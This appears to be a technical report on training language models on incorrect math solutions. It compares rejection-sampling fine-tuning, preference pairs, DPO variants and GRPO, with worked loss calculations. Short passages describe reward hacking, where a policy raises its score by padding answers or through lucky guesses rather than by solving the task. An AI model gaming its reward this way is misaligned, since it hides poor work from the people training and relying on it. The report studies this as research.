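# Training on incorrect model responses: preference pairs and reward models compared with rejection-sampling fine-tuning

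## Sampling answers, checking them, and two ways to train on the result

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on solutions it has produced itself. The model generates many solutions to the same math problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the model is then trained on the solutions that passed. The failed solutions go unused. Other methods also train on the failures, either by contrasting a failed solution with a successful one or by lowering the probability that the model produces the failed solution again. The choice matters because every attempt takes computing time, and a model can easily fail on half of its attempts.

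### How one problem yields many solutions

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same problem soon diverge. For example, a problem might ask how many apples Mia has left if she starts with 20 and fills 4 bags with 3 apples each. One run multiplies 4 by 3 and subtracts 12 from 20, another subtracts 3 four times, and a third incorrectly subtracts 4 and then 3 and gets 13. A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. A low temperature makes the program draw the most likely tokens more often. Greedy decoding, the extreme case, always takes the most likely token and so gives only one solution per problem.

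Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy. A policy gives a probability for each possible action in a given situation (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*). Here the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. For instance, a policy might put 60% of its probability on responses to the apple problem that end in 8 and 25% on responses that end in 13, and training changes these percentages.

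### What the answer checker can and cannot tell

Answers to math problems are easy to label because many problems come with a short reference answer. The answer checker, which many researchers call a verifier, is an ordinary program that needs no human reader or second language model. The one in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it into a standard form, and compares the resulting string with the reference. If the strings differ, it tests whether they are mathematically equivalent, because the same number can be written as 2/4, 0.5 or 1/2.

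Checking final answers is unsuitable for many math problems. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed proof problems from their training set because matching a final answer does little to verify a proof. They also removed multiple-choice questions because a model can pick an option without useful reasoning.

We call a response correct if its final answer matches the known answer and incorrect if it does not, regardless of the reasoning. For example, a model asked to simplify 16/64 might strike out the 6 in the numerator and the denominator and report 1/4. The checker accepts this response because the answer is right, even though the reasoning is faulty. Such a response is called a false-positive solution.

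Checkers also reject correct answers. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the reference answer to a probability problem was 448/15625, and a rule-based checker rejected its decimal equivalent, 0.028672. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept across mathematics datasets are right, but the checkers recognise only 86 to 93% of the right answers on average. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that three rule-based checkers recognised only 35 to 58% of the right answers on a dataset with more varied answer formats. On such a dataset, a good part of the responses labelled incorrect are actually correct. RFT only loses some usable examples as a result, but a method that penalises responses labelled incorrect trains the model away from good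 solutions.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and where it came from

Training a language model on its own checked reasoning goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), published by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues in 2022. They showed a six-billion-parameter model a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to generate the next training set, repeating until accuracy stopped rising. They assumed that reasoning that reaches the right answer is generally better than reasoning that doesn't.

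Zelikman and colleagues also wrote down what the filter does, and their formula puts the subject of the later debate in one line. The quantity to increase, J, is the expected number of problems the model gets right, and the direction in which to change the model's parameters is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

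Here $x_i$ is a problem, $y_i$ is its known answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the model's reasoning and answer. The gradient of the logarithm is the change that makes this response more probable. The factor in front of it is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, so an incorrect response contributes nothing.

In STaR, a problem that the model never solved gave no training signal, and the loop soon stopped solving new problems. STaR addressed this with rationalization, which puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, has the model reason towards it, and stores the resulting text as if there had been no hint. This lets the model train on problems it had failed to solve, but STaR still discards the failed responses.

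The name RFT comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Working at Alibaba with Meta's LLaMA models, they began with a model that they had already fine-tuned on the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7.
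2. Check them: discard every solution with a wrong final answer, and also every solution whose arithmetic fails when Python recomputes it.
3. Remove duplicates. Each solution contains a list of equations, and only one solution per distinct list survives. A different order counts as a different list (3 + 4 = 7 against 4 + 3 = 7), on the reasoning that a model should see that the order can change.
4. Add the survivors to the original written solutions and fine-tune the pre-trained model on the whole set by ordinary next-token prediction, which raises the probability of each token in the training text given the tokens before it.

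The third step removes most of the correct solutions. With 100 samples per problem, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53.3 correct solutions on average, of which only 5.25 were distinct. For the 33-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.7 and 2.78. The model with more distinct solutions also gained more accuracy on GSM8K. The smaller model rose from 35.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 41.7%, while the larger one stayed at about 54.5%. Drawing more samples brings diminishing returns, since doubling them from 50 to 100 raised the smaller model's distinct solutions only from 3.94 to 5.25. This repetition among correct responses is one practical reason to reconsider the responses that step 2 discards.

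Keeping only correct responses also tilts the training data towards easy problems, because the model solves those more often (*Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, 2025). In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 responses to each of 100 problems, 34 of which were hard for the model. After exact duplicates were removed, only 595 of the 7,961 remaining correct responses were to the hard problems. Capping the number of solutions per problem would reduce the imbalance, but it wouldn't help with problems the model never solves.

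"Rejection sampling" has a wider meaning outside mathematics. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the name to statistics, where it means drawing samples from a convenient distribution and keeping only those that pass a test. Developers of chat models commonly use a trained scoring model as the test, because a request for advice has no answer key. Some researchers draw the solutions from a stronger teacher model instead of the model being trained. In both variations, the model still trains only on samples that passed the test.

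Yuan and colleagues ran the recipe once, while STaR and two later methods from 2023, ReST and ReST-EM, repeat it. A single round uses only responses that the starting model could already produce. In repeated rounds, each new set of samples comes from a better model, so a problem that gave no correct response in the first round may give several in the third. Zelikman and colleagues began training each round from the original model to avoid overfitting, whereas Chaudhry continued from the previous round's weights.

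One round of RFT is offline training, in which all the responses exist before training starts. Online training samples responses from the current model, updates it, and samples the next batch from the updated model. Lanchantin and colleagues treat the two as ends of a scale, based on how many updates pass between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Online training refreshes that model after every update, offline training never does, and repeated RFT falls in between.

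### Keeping the incorrect responses

Patel lists the absence of learning from mistakes among the weaknesses of rejection sampling, because nothing in the method penalises an error that the model keeps repeating in the rejected samples. This is slightly too strong, since probabilities add up to one and making correct responses more likely must make some other responses less likely. But RFT doesn't control which responses become less likely, and an error that shares most of its text with a correct solution may well become more likely too.

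One family of alternatives trains a second model, called a reward model, which takes a problem and a response and scores the response. It learns from preference pairs, each with a problem, a chosen response and a rejected one (here, usually a correct and an incorrect solution). Its scores can be used to pick the best of several responses when someone uses the system, or to guide the training of the policy. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) presents V-STaR, a successor to STaR, as a direct answer to the waste of discarding solutions. V-STaR trains a reward model on the solutions STaR would discard.

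Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without the second model. It widens the gap between the probability of the correct solution and that of the incorrect one. Reinforcement learning does not use pairs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common version for mathematics, the policy generates a group of responses to one problem, and an update makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

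DPO on such pairs and GRPO both need correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. When the responses are all correct or all incorrect, DPO has no pair to train on, and in GRPO no response's reward differs from the group's average. Lanchantin and colleagues skip these problems, which removed roughly half of the mathematics samples in each batch of their training. So incorrect responses to the hardest problems, which the model always fails, usually go unused under these methods too.

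Any training signal can also lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task better. In Patel's example, if a reward model favours long answers, the policy may start padding them. An answer checker is harder to hack because padding does not correct a wrong answer, but the checker still rewards lucky guesses and errors that cancel out.

### The question, and what to measure

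Measuring what training on incorrect responses adds to training on the correct ones alone requires comparing the methods on the same problems, with the same sampled responses and the same answer checker. Each of these conditions is easy to break. Chaudhry gave RFT and GRPO the same problems and the same checker, and on two of three problem sets the same number of responses, but GRPO drew fresh responses at each of 300 steps while RFT drew once from the starting model. As Chaudhry acknowledges, a gap between the two therefore reflects fresh sampling and several other differences as well as the use of incorrect responses. An experiment on a fixed set of responses avoids this problem, but reinforcement learning seldom operates in that setting.

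This report compares the methods on final accuracy, exposure to reward hacking, and the amount of data they need. Accuracy usually means the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct, which can be much higher. In Chaudhry's tests, 42.5% of the untrained model's individual responses were correct, but with 64 attempts per problem it solved 98 of 100 problems. A method can raise single-attempt accuracy while leaving pass@k unchanged or even lowering it.

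Exposure to reward hacking has no such standard unit, so researchers have to judge it from indirect signs. For example, a reward model's score may keep rising after true accuracy has stopped improving, or false-positive solutions may make up a growing share of the responses a checker accepts.

"Data efficiency" needs the most care because it can refer to the number of problems, the number of sampled responses, or the amount of computation. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count responses by multiplying problems per batch by responses per problem and by the number of updates. The choice of unit can change which training setup looks more efficient. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, ran GRPO on grade-school problems with either 5 or 64 responses per problem. The model learned faster per training problem with 64 responses,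 but reached comparable accuracy with much less computation when given 5. Final accuracy was about the same in both cases. The unit also matters when comparing methods, as in Chaudhry's experiments with RFT and GRPO. On the problems of mixed difficulty, each method drew 19,200 responses, but RFT kept fewer than half of its responses and trained on 15.9 million tokens, compared with 23.0 million for GRPO. On the easy problems, the two methods again drew equal numbers of responses, but RFT kept most of its responses and trained on them several times, for a total of 47.2 million tokens compared with GRPO's 12.4 million.

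## How incorrect responses are paired and what the losses compute

Suppose a model answers the apple problem eight times (Mia starts with 20 apples and fills 4 bags with 3 apples each), and the answer checker accepts three of the responses:

| Response | Working | Final answer | Checker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | correct |
| B | 20 − 3 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 8 | 8 | correct |
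| C | 3 × 4 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | correct |
| D | 20 − 4 = 16, then 16 − 3 = 13 | 13 | incorrect |
| E | 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 + 12 = 32 | 32 | incorrect |
| F | 4 + 3 = 7, then 20 − 7 = 13 | 13 | incorrect |
| G | 20 − 3 = 17 | 17 | incorrect |
| H | 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 9 | 9 | incorrect |

RFT trains on the three correct responses, A, B and C, and drops the five incorrect ones. A method that trains on preference pairs can match each correct response with each incorrect one, which gives up to 15 pairs. Those 15 pairs contain only eight different responses, so they hold much less information than 15 pairs of fresh responses would. Researchers usually train on a selection of the possible pairs.

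### Choosing which responses to pair

The simplest procedure repeatedly draws one correct and one incorrect response at random until it has enough pairs. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the responses more evenly. They listed the correct and incorrect responses separately and stepped through both lists together, returning to the top of a list when it ran out. On the apple problem this gives A–D, B–E, C–F, A–G, B–H, C–D and so on. They sampled 30 solutions per problem and took 10 pairs. Ten pairs from the apple problem would use every incorrect response twice and every correct one three or four times.

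Another approach pairs responses by how much their texts differ. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. A and H are one character apart, while A and D share very little. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, matched each correct solution with the incorrect one at the greatest edit distance, so A would not be paired with H if a less similar response was available. They took the idea from Pal and colleagues, who had trouble with random pairing, as Setlur, Garg and colleagues recount in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*.

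Hwang and colleagues also used each solution only once, so the apple problem gives three pairs and leaves two incorrect responses unused. A problem can't give more pairs than it has correct responses or incorrect responses, whichever is fewer. They drew 100 samples per problem, so a problem with 50 correct solutions could give 50 pairs and one with 95 could give only 5. They capped each problem at eight pairs to keep the evenly split problems from dominating the training data.

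Their solutions ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 13", and after a failed run they also removed that sentence from every rejected solution. With it included, the trained model had begun to contradict itself, giving final answers unrelated to its own reasoning.

The incorrect side of a pair can come from a source other than the model being trained. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, split the human-written solutions in GSM8K into 34,197 single steps. For each step that contained digits, they made a rejected version by replacing every digit with a random one, so "20 − 12 = 8" might become "57 − 31 = 2". In a second variant of the method, a weaker language model wrote the rejected step. Corrupting digits takes almost no computation, but it produces errors that the trained model might never make.

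### Finding the step where a solution goes wrong

Response E begins with a correct step, 4 × 3 = 12, and goes wrong only when it adds instead of subtracting. Rejecting the whole response also penalises the correct step. If the chosen response begins with exactly the same words, its effect on those words cancels the penalty, but two solutions usually phrase the same step differently.

A step-level pair avoids this by starting at the error. Hwang and colleagues built theirs from the whole-solution pairs described above:

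1. Take an incorrect solution and cut it after its first step. Have the model finish it four times at a temperature of 0.7, and check the answers.
2. If at least one of the four reaches the right answer, cut after the next step instead and repeat.
3. Stop at the first step from which all four continuations fail. They call this step the first pit.
4. Make a new prompt from the problem and all steps before the pit. The rejected side is the pit alone, without anything that follows it. The chosen side is a complete, correct continuation from the same point.

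For response E, suppose that three of the four continuations from "4 × 3 = 12" reach 8, and none of the four from "20 + 12 = 32" do, so the second step is the pit. The new prompt is the apple problem followed by "4 × 3 = 12". The rejected text is "20 + 12 = 32", and the chosen text might be "20 − 12 = 8, so Mia has 8 apples left". If the pit is the first step, the chosen text is the original correct solution. If the search finds no pit, the method discards the pair, since the model can evidently still recover.

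Setlur and colleagues describe a related version that pairs a full correct solution, as the chosen side, with the incorrect solution up to and including the pit, as the rejected side. They express the search through a Q-value, which here is the probability of reaching the right answer from a partial solution. The continuations provide an estimate of that probability.

With four continuations the estimate is rough. If the model recovers from a step 30% of the time, all four continuations will fail in about 24% of searches (0.7⁴), and the procedure will label a recoverable step as a pit. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of continuations from 4 to 32 on MATH, a set of competition problems, the average pit moved from step 1.86 to step 3.13. So a pit is a step from which this particular model rarely recovers, which may or may not be the first mathematical error. For a seven-billion-parameter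 model, they report that the search added only 2.7 GPU hours to a pipeline that otherwise took 38.5.

### The loss for a reward model

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score that a reward model gives response $y$ to problem $x$. To train the reward model on pairs, researchers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response is the better one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

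$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner"), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"), and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response D at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17, and if they were equal, it would be 0.69. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. This raises the scores of correct responses and lowers those of incorrect ones, with the largest adjustments coming from pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

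The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss of 0.37. Both responses in a pair answer the same problem, so training doesn't determine how scores for one problem compare with scores for another. The scores can be used to pick the best of eight solutions to the apple problem, but a score of 1.2 doesn't by itself indicate that a solution is right.

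### The loss for direct preference optimization

DPO applies the same formula to the policy. It starts from a common goal in reinforcement learning, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. For the policy that best balances the two, the reward of a response has a simple form, which *AlphaPO* (2025) gives as

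$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ depends only on the problem, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

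$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is a response's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It measures how far training has moved that probability. Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for response A and −3 for response D. The policy now gives A about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and D about a twentieth. Multiplying the gap of 5 between the log-ratios by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69, even if the policy already gives A a higher probability than D, because the loss depends only on the change from the reference model.

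The DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the loss in two and shows that both parts have the same weight, which is $\beta$ times one minus the sigmoid of the margin. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training, about 0.038 at a margin of 0.5, and below 0.005 at a margin of 3, so DPO mostly stops training on pairs it has already separated. A margin of 3 requires a gap of 30 between the log-ratios when $\beta$ is 0.1, but a gap of only 3 when $\beta$ is 1, which is why a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

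Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also have a gap of 5 and therefore the same loss of 0.47, although A has lost almost two-thirds of its original probability. This drop in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues observed it under plain DPO, where the probability of the chosen solutions fell during training while the margin kept growing.

### Changes that protect the correct response

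Pang and colleagues dealt with this by adding the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen response, the same loss that RFT uses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$ and, on GSM8K, $\beta = 0.1$. The added term increases whenever the probability of the correct response falls, even if the margin is growing.

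Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that at these settings the added term's weight on the chosen response is at least ten times DPO's, and that the policy may drift far from the reference model as a result. But their formula for the added term omits the division by length. With it, a 100-token response gets a weight of 0.01 from the added term and 0.05 from DPO at the start of training, and the added term's weight becomes larger only once the margin passes about 2.2. Their objection therefore applies much more to versions that skip the division, though they are right that the balance shifts during training, because DPO's weight shrinks while $\alpha$ stays fixed.

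DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response, Cho and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_w))\big)$$

When the log-ratios are +2 and −3, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as for DPO. When they are −1 and −6, $\hat r(y_w)$ is −0.1. If $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, is 5, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the whole margin and returns the loss to 0.69. The policy can remove the penalty by making the correct response more likely again, or offset it by making the incorrect response even less likely. For example, log-ratios of −1 and −11 bring the loss back to 0.47. Cho and colleagues criticise the method for this reason,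 and instead replace the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. With an equal mixture, the mixed probability can never fall below half its original value, so the policy gains little by pushing the probability of the incorrect response towards zero.

Other losses do without the reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and requires the chosen one to lead by a set amount. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, simplified this further by removing the sigmoid as well, and they gave the incorrect response a smaller weight. They call their method REDI, and its loss is

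$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the weight on the incorrect response. At 0, the loss is ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses. At 1, both responses count equally, and Xu and colleagues found that training could then collapse if the learning rate was too high, with accuracy and the probabilities of both responses dropping fast. An $\alpha$ below 1 makes it harder to improve the loss by lowering both probabilities. If the average log-probability per token falls for both responses, the loss at an $\alpha$ of 1 still improves when the incorrect response falls further than the correct one. At 0.5, the incorrect response has to fall more than twice as far.

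REDI's loss has no sigmoid, so it is simple to write down, but its push on a pair doesn't weaken once the two responses are well separated. Even with a low $\alpha$, REDI therefore depends more than DPO does on a well-chosen learning rate and on stopping training in time.

Xu and colleagues took both the correct and incorrect responses in their pairs from a stronger teacher model. When the teacher failed before finding a correct solution, they paired that solution with one of the failed attempts.

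### Scoring each response without pairing it

Responses A to H can also be used individually. The most direct way is to give each correct response a reward of +1 and each incorrect one a reward of −1, and to change the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} R_i\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$. With rewards of 1 and 0 this would be the update from STaR. With +1 and −1, the apple problem gives three pushes up and five pushes down. The balance depends on the difficulty of the problem, so a model that fails most of its attempts spends most of its training lowering probabilities.

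GRPO's comparison with the group average corrects for this. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second neural network to predict how much reward to expect on a problem. GRPO, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) credits to the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs only the rewards in the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s + \delta}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

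$G$ is the number of responses in the group, $\mu$ is their average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward for the apple problem is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct response scores about +1.29 and each incorrect one about −0.77. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same scores, because the formula removes differences in the rewards' scale and starting point.

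The numbers depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The formula above, which follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), divides by the group size of 8. Dividing by 7 instead, as statisticians often do for small samples, gives +1.21 and −0.72.

The three positive scores and the five negative ones add up to zero, so each correct response counts five-thirds as much as each incorrect one. Apart from the overall step size and GRPO's adjustment for length, DPO on all 15 pairs weights these eight responses the same way at the first update, because each correct response appears in five pairs and each incorrect one in three. The methods diverge afterwards because DPO reduces its weight on pairs it has separated, while GRPO draws and scores new responses.

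Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight. If only one of the eight responses were correct, it would get +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. If seven were correct, the incorrect one would get −2.65. Lambert describes this as a bias towards problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If a checker wrongly rejects one right answer on an easy problem, that answer therefore gets the heaviest penalty.

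GRPO then uses the scores in the following objective, which training tries to increase:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in response $i$, divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range around 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in response D had a probability of 0.50 when sampled, the token stops contributing to the downward push once its probability has dropped to 0.40. This limits the damage one batch of incorrect responses can do. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

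Dividing by $|y_i|$ spreads a response's score over its tokens. A 100-token incorrect response gets ten times the penalty per token of a 1,000-token one, so a model can reduce the per-token penalty for an incorrect response by making it longer. *OR Else* mentions a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, whose developers traced a tendency towards longer responses to a bias in the original objective.

### When every response is correct, or every one is incorrect

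The methods differ most on problems where the checker gives all eight responses the same label:

| Method | Three correct, five incorrect | All eight correct | All eight incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | trains on the three correct | trains on all eight | no training signal |
| Reward model or DPO | up to 15 pairs | no pairs | no pairs |
| Fixed reward of +1 or −1 | raises three, lowers five | raises all eight | lowers all eight |
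| GRPO | +1.29 and −0.77 | all scores zero | all scores zero |

Hwang and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from their DeepSeek-Math model. It found at least one correct solution to 99.2% of the GSM8K training problems, but only 89.6% of the problems gave a pair, mainly because the model solved some of them every time. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 82.4% and 82.3%, so nearly all the problems without a pair were ones the model never solved.

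Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the list of correct responses, so that problems the model always failed still produced pairs. In later rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get more incorrect responses to problems the model solved too reliably.

In GRPO, a larger group is more likely to contain a correct response. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight has no correct response in about 66% of cases, and a group of 64 has none in about 4%. But if only one of the 64 responses is correct, most of the group still has identical rewards, and *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the guidance from such groups as limited.

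A fixed reward of −1 gives a signal even when all eight responses are incorrect, because it lowers the probability of each. The lost probability has to go to other responses, but without a correct response in the group, it can go to a new wrong answer as easily as to the correct answer, 8.

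## Theory: what training on an incorrect response does to a model

Whether lowering the probability of an incorrect response helps depends on which other responses become more likely. The simplest case is a single token, where a few lines of algebra give the answer.

### Where the probability of a penalised token goes

For every token in the vocabulary, the network computes a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning into a part that rewards correct responses and a part that penalises incorrect ones, and derived how each part moves the logits. Their loss for one token is $-R\,\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the probability of the sampled token $y$ and the reward $R$ is +1 or −1. One step down this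 loss changes the logit $z_v$ of token $v$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ -R\,\pi_y\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model has written "4 × 3 = 12, then 20" for the apple problem, and the next token can be "+", "−" or the word "minus". The sampling program draws "+", the response ends in 32, and the reward is −1. The table also has a column for a reward of +1, which the same token would receive if later errors happened to produce the correct answer, 8.

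| Next token | Probability | Logit change, reward +1 | Logit change, reward −1 | Probability after one penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + (sampled) | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| − | 0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.36 |
| minus | 0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.23 |

Rewarding a sampled token lowers the probability of every other token, including good alternatives, while penalizing it raises the others in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Researchers call these earlier probabilities the model's prior.

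Zhu and colleagues further conclude from the formula that penalising an incorrect response does little damage to the ordinary grammar in it, because the factor $1-\pi_y$ makes the update small when the model was nearly certain of a token. They also conclude that the penalties stop once the model no longer makes the error. But the small updates preserve confident mistakes too, since the probability of a wrong token hardly changes if it starts at 0.99.

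They contrast the penalty with an entropy bonus, a common way to keep a model's output varied by rewarding an even spread of probability. In the example, the bonus would change the three logits by about −0.17, +0.05 and +0.12. It raises the least likely token most, whether or not that token makes sense.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments used the probability ratio from GRPO's objective instead of the probability. At the start of an update, this divides every entry in the formula by $\pi_y$. The direction stays the same, but the change is much larger when the sampled token is rare. If the token has a probability of 0.01, its logit changes by about 0.99 instead of 0.01.

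### What the penalty assumes about the model

A penalty contains no information about which alternative is right. It helps in the example because both alternatives are subtraction. If "×" had a probability of 0.3 and "−" only 0.2, multiplication, which is also wrong, would gain more than subtraction. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend their method for models with a strong prior, and they worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well. They also saw performance decline after hundreds of updates on incorrect responses alone, but not when they kept a tenth of the usual weight on correct responses.

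An alternative can even lose probability when a different token gets the penalty. The algebra above implies that, for a small step, alternative $v$ gains only if

$$\pi_v > \sum_u \pi_u^2 - \pi_y$$

If the penalised token is the model's most likely one, the right-hand side is never positive, so every alternative gains probability. Penalising an unlikely token can make some alternatives less likely. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.70, "−" 0.28 and "×" 0.02, and the penalty falls on "×". The threshold is then about 0.55. With the ratio-based update and a step of size 1, the incorrect "+" rises to 0.79 and the correct "−" falls to 0.21.

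Online training rarely runs into this, because the sampling program draws "×" only 2% of the time and "+", which is also penalised, 70% of the time. But training on a fixed set of responses can keep penalising an incorrect response long after the model has stopped producing it.

Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis carries over to GRPO because clipping limits the size of an update but keeps its direction. This is true for a single token, but *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows why it may not be true for a whole batch. Clipping removes some tokens from the update, which can change the update's overall direction. The variance of the probability ratio grows roughly with $(1-\pi)^2$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so it is about 81 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with 0.9. Low-probability tokens contribute most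 to the update while the model is still close to the one that generated the responses. After many updates on the same responses, clipping removes most of these tokens, and high-probability tokens contribute most instead.

### Rewards and penalties agree on average

In the objective that Zhu and colleagues split, one part raises the total probability of all correct responses and the other lowers the total probability of all incorrect ones. The two totals add up to one, so the parts have exactly the same gradient. The three-token example confirms this. Assume that "+" always leads to a wrong answer and the other two tokens always lead to the right one, and use the log-probability updates of ordinary policy-gradient training:

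- **Penalties only.** Half of the draws are "+", and each changes the logits of "+", "−" and "minus" by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. Averaged over all draws, this gives −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10.
- **Rewards only.** The 30% of draws that are "−" change the logits by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. The 20% that are "minus" change them by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. The average is again −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10.

With unlimited samples, then, incorrect responses would add nothing to what correct ones already provide. But a real update uses only a handful of samples per problem, so training on correct responses and training on incorrect ones have different effects. Each reward for "−" lowers the probability of "minus", which is equally correct. If the program happens to draw "−" first, the next batch will contain fewer responses with "minus", and "−" can keep gaining probability as this repeats. Penalizing "+" raises the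 probability of both correct answers. This is a reason to expect that training on correct responses alone reduces variety, and that drawing more samples per update would shrink the difference between the two kinds of training.

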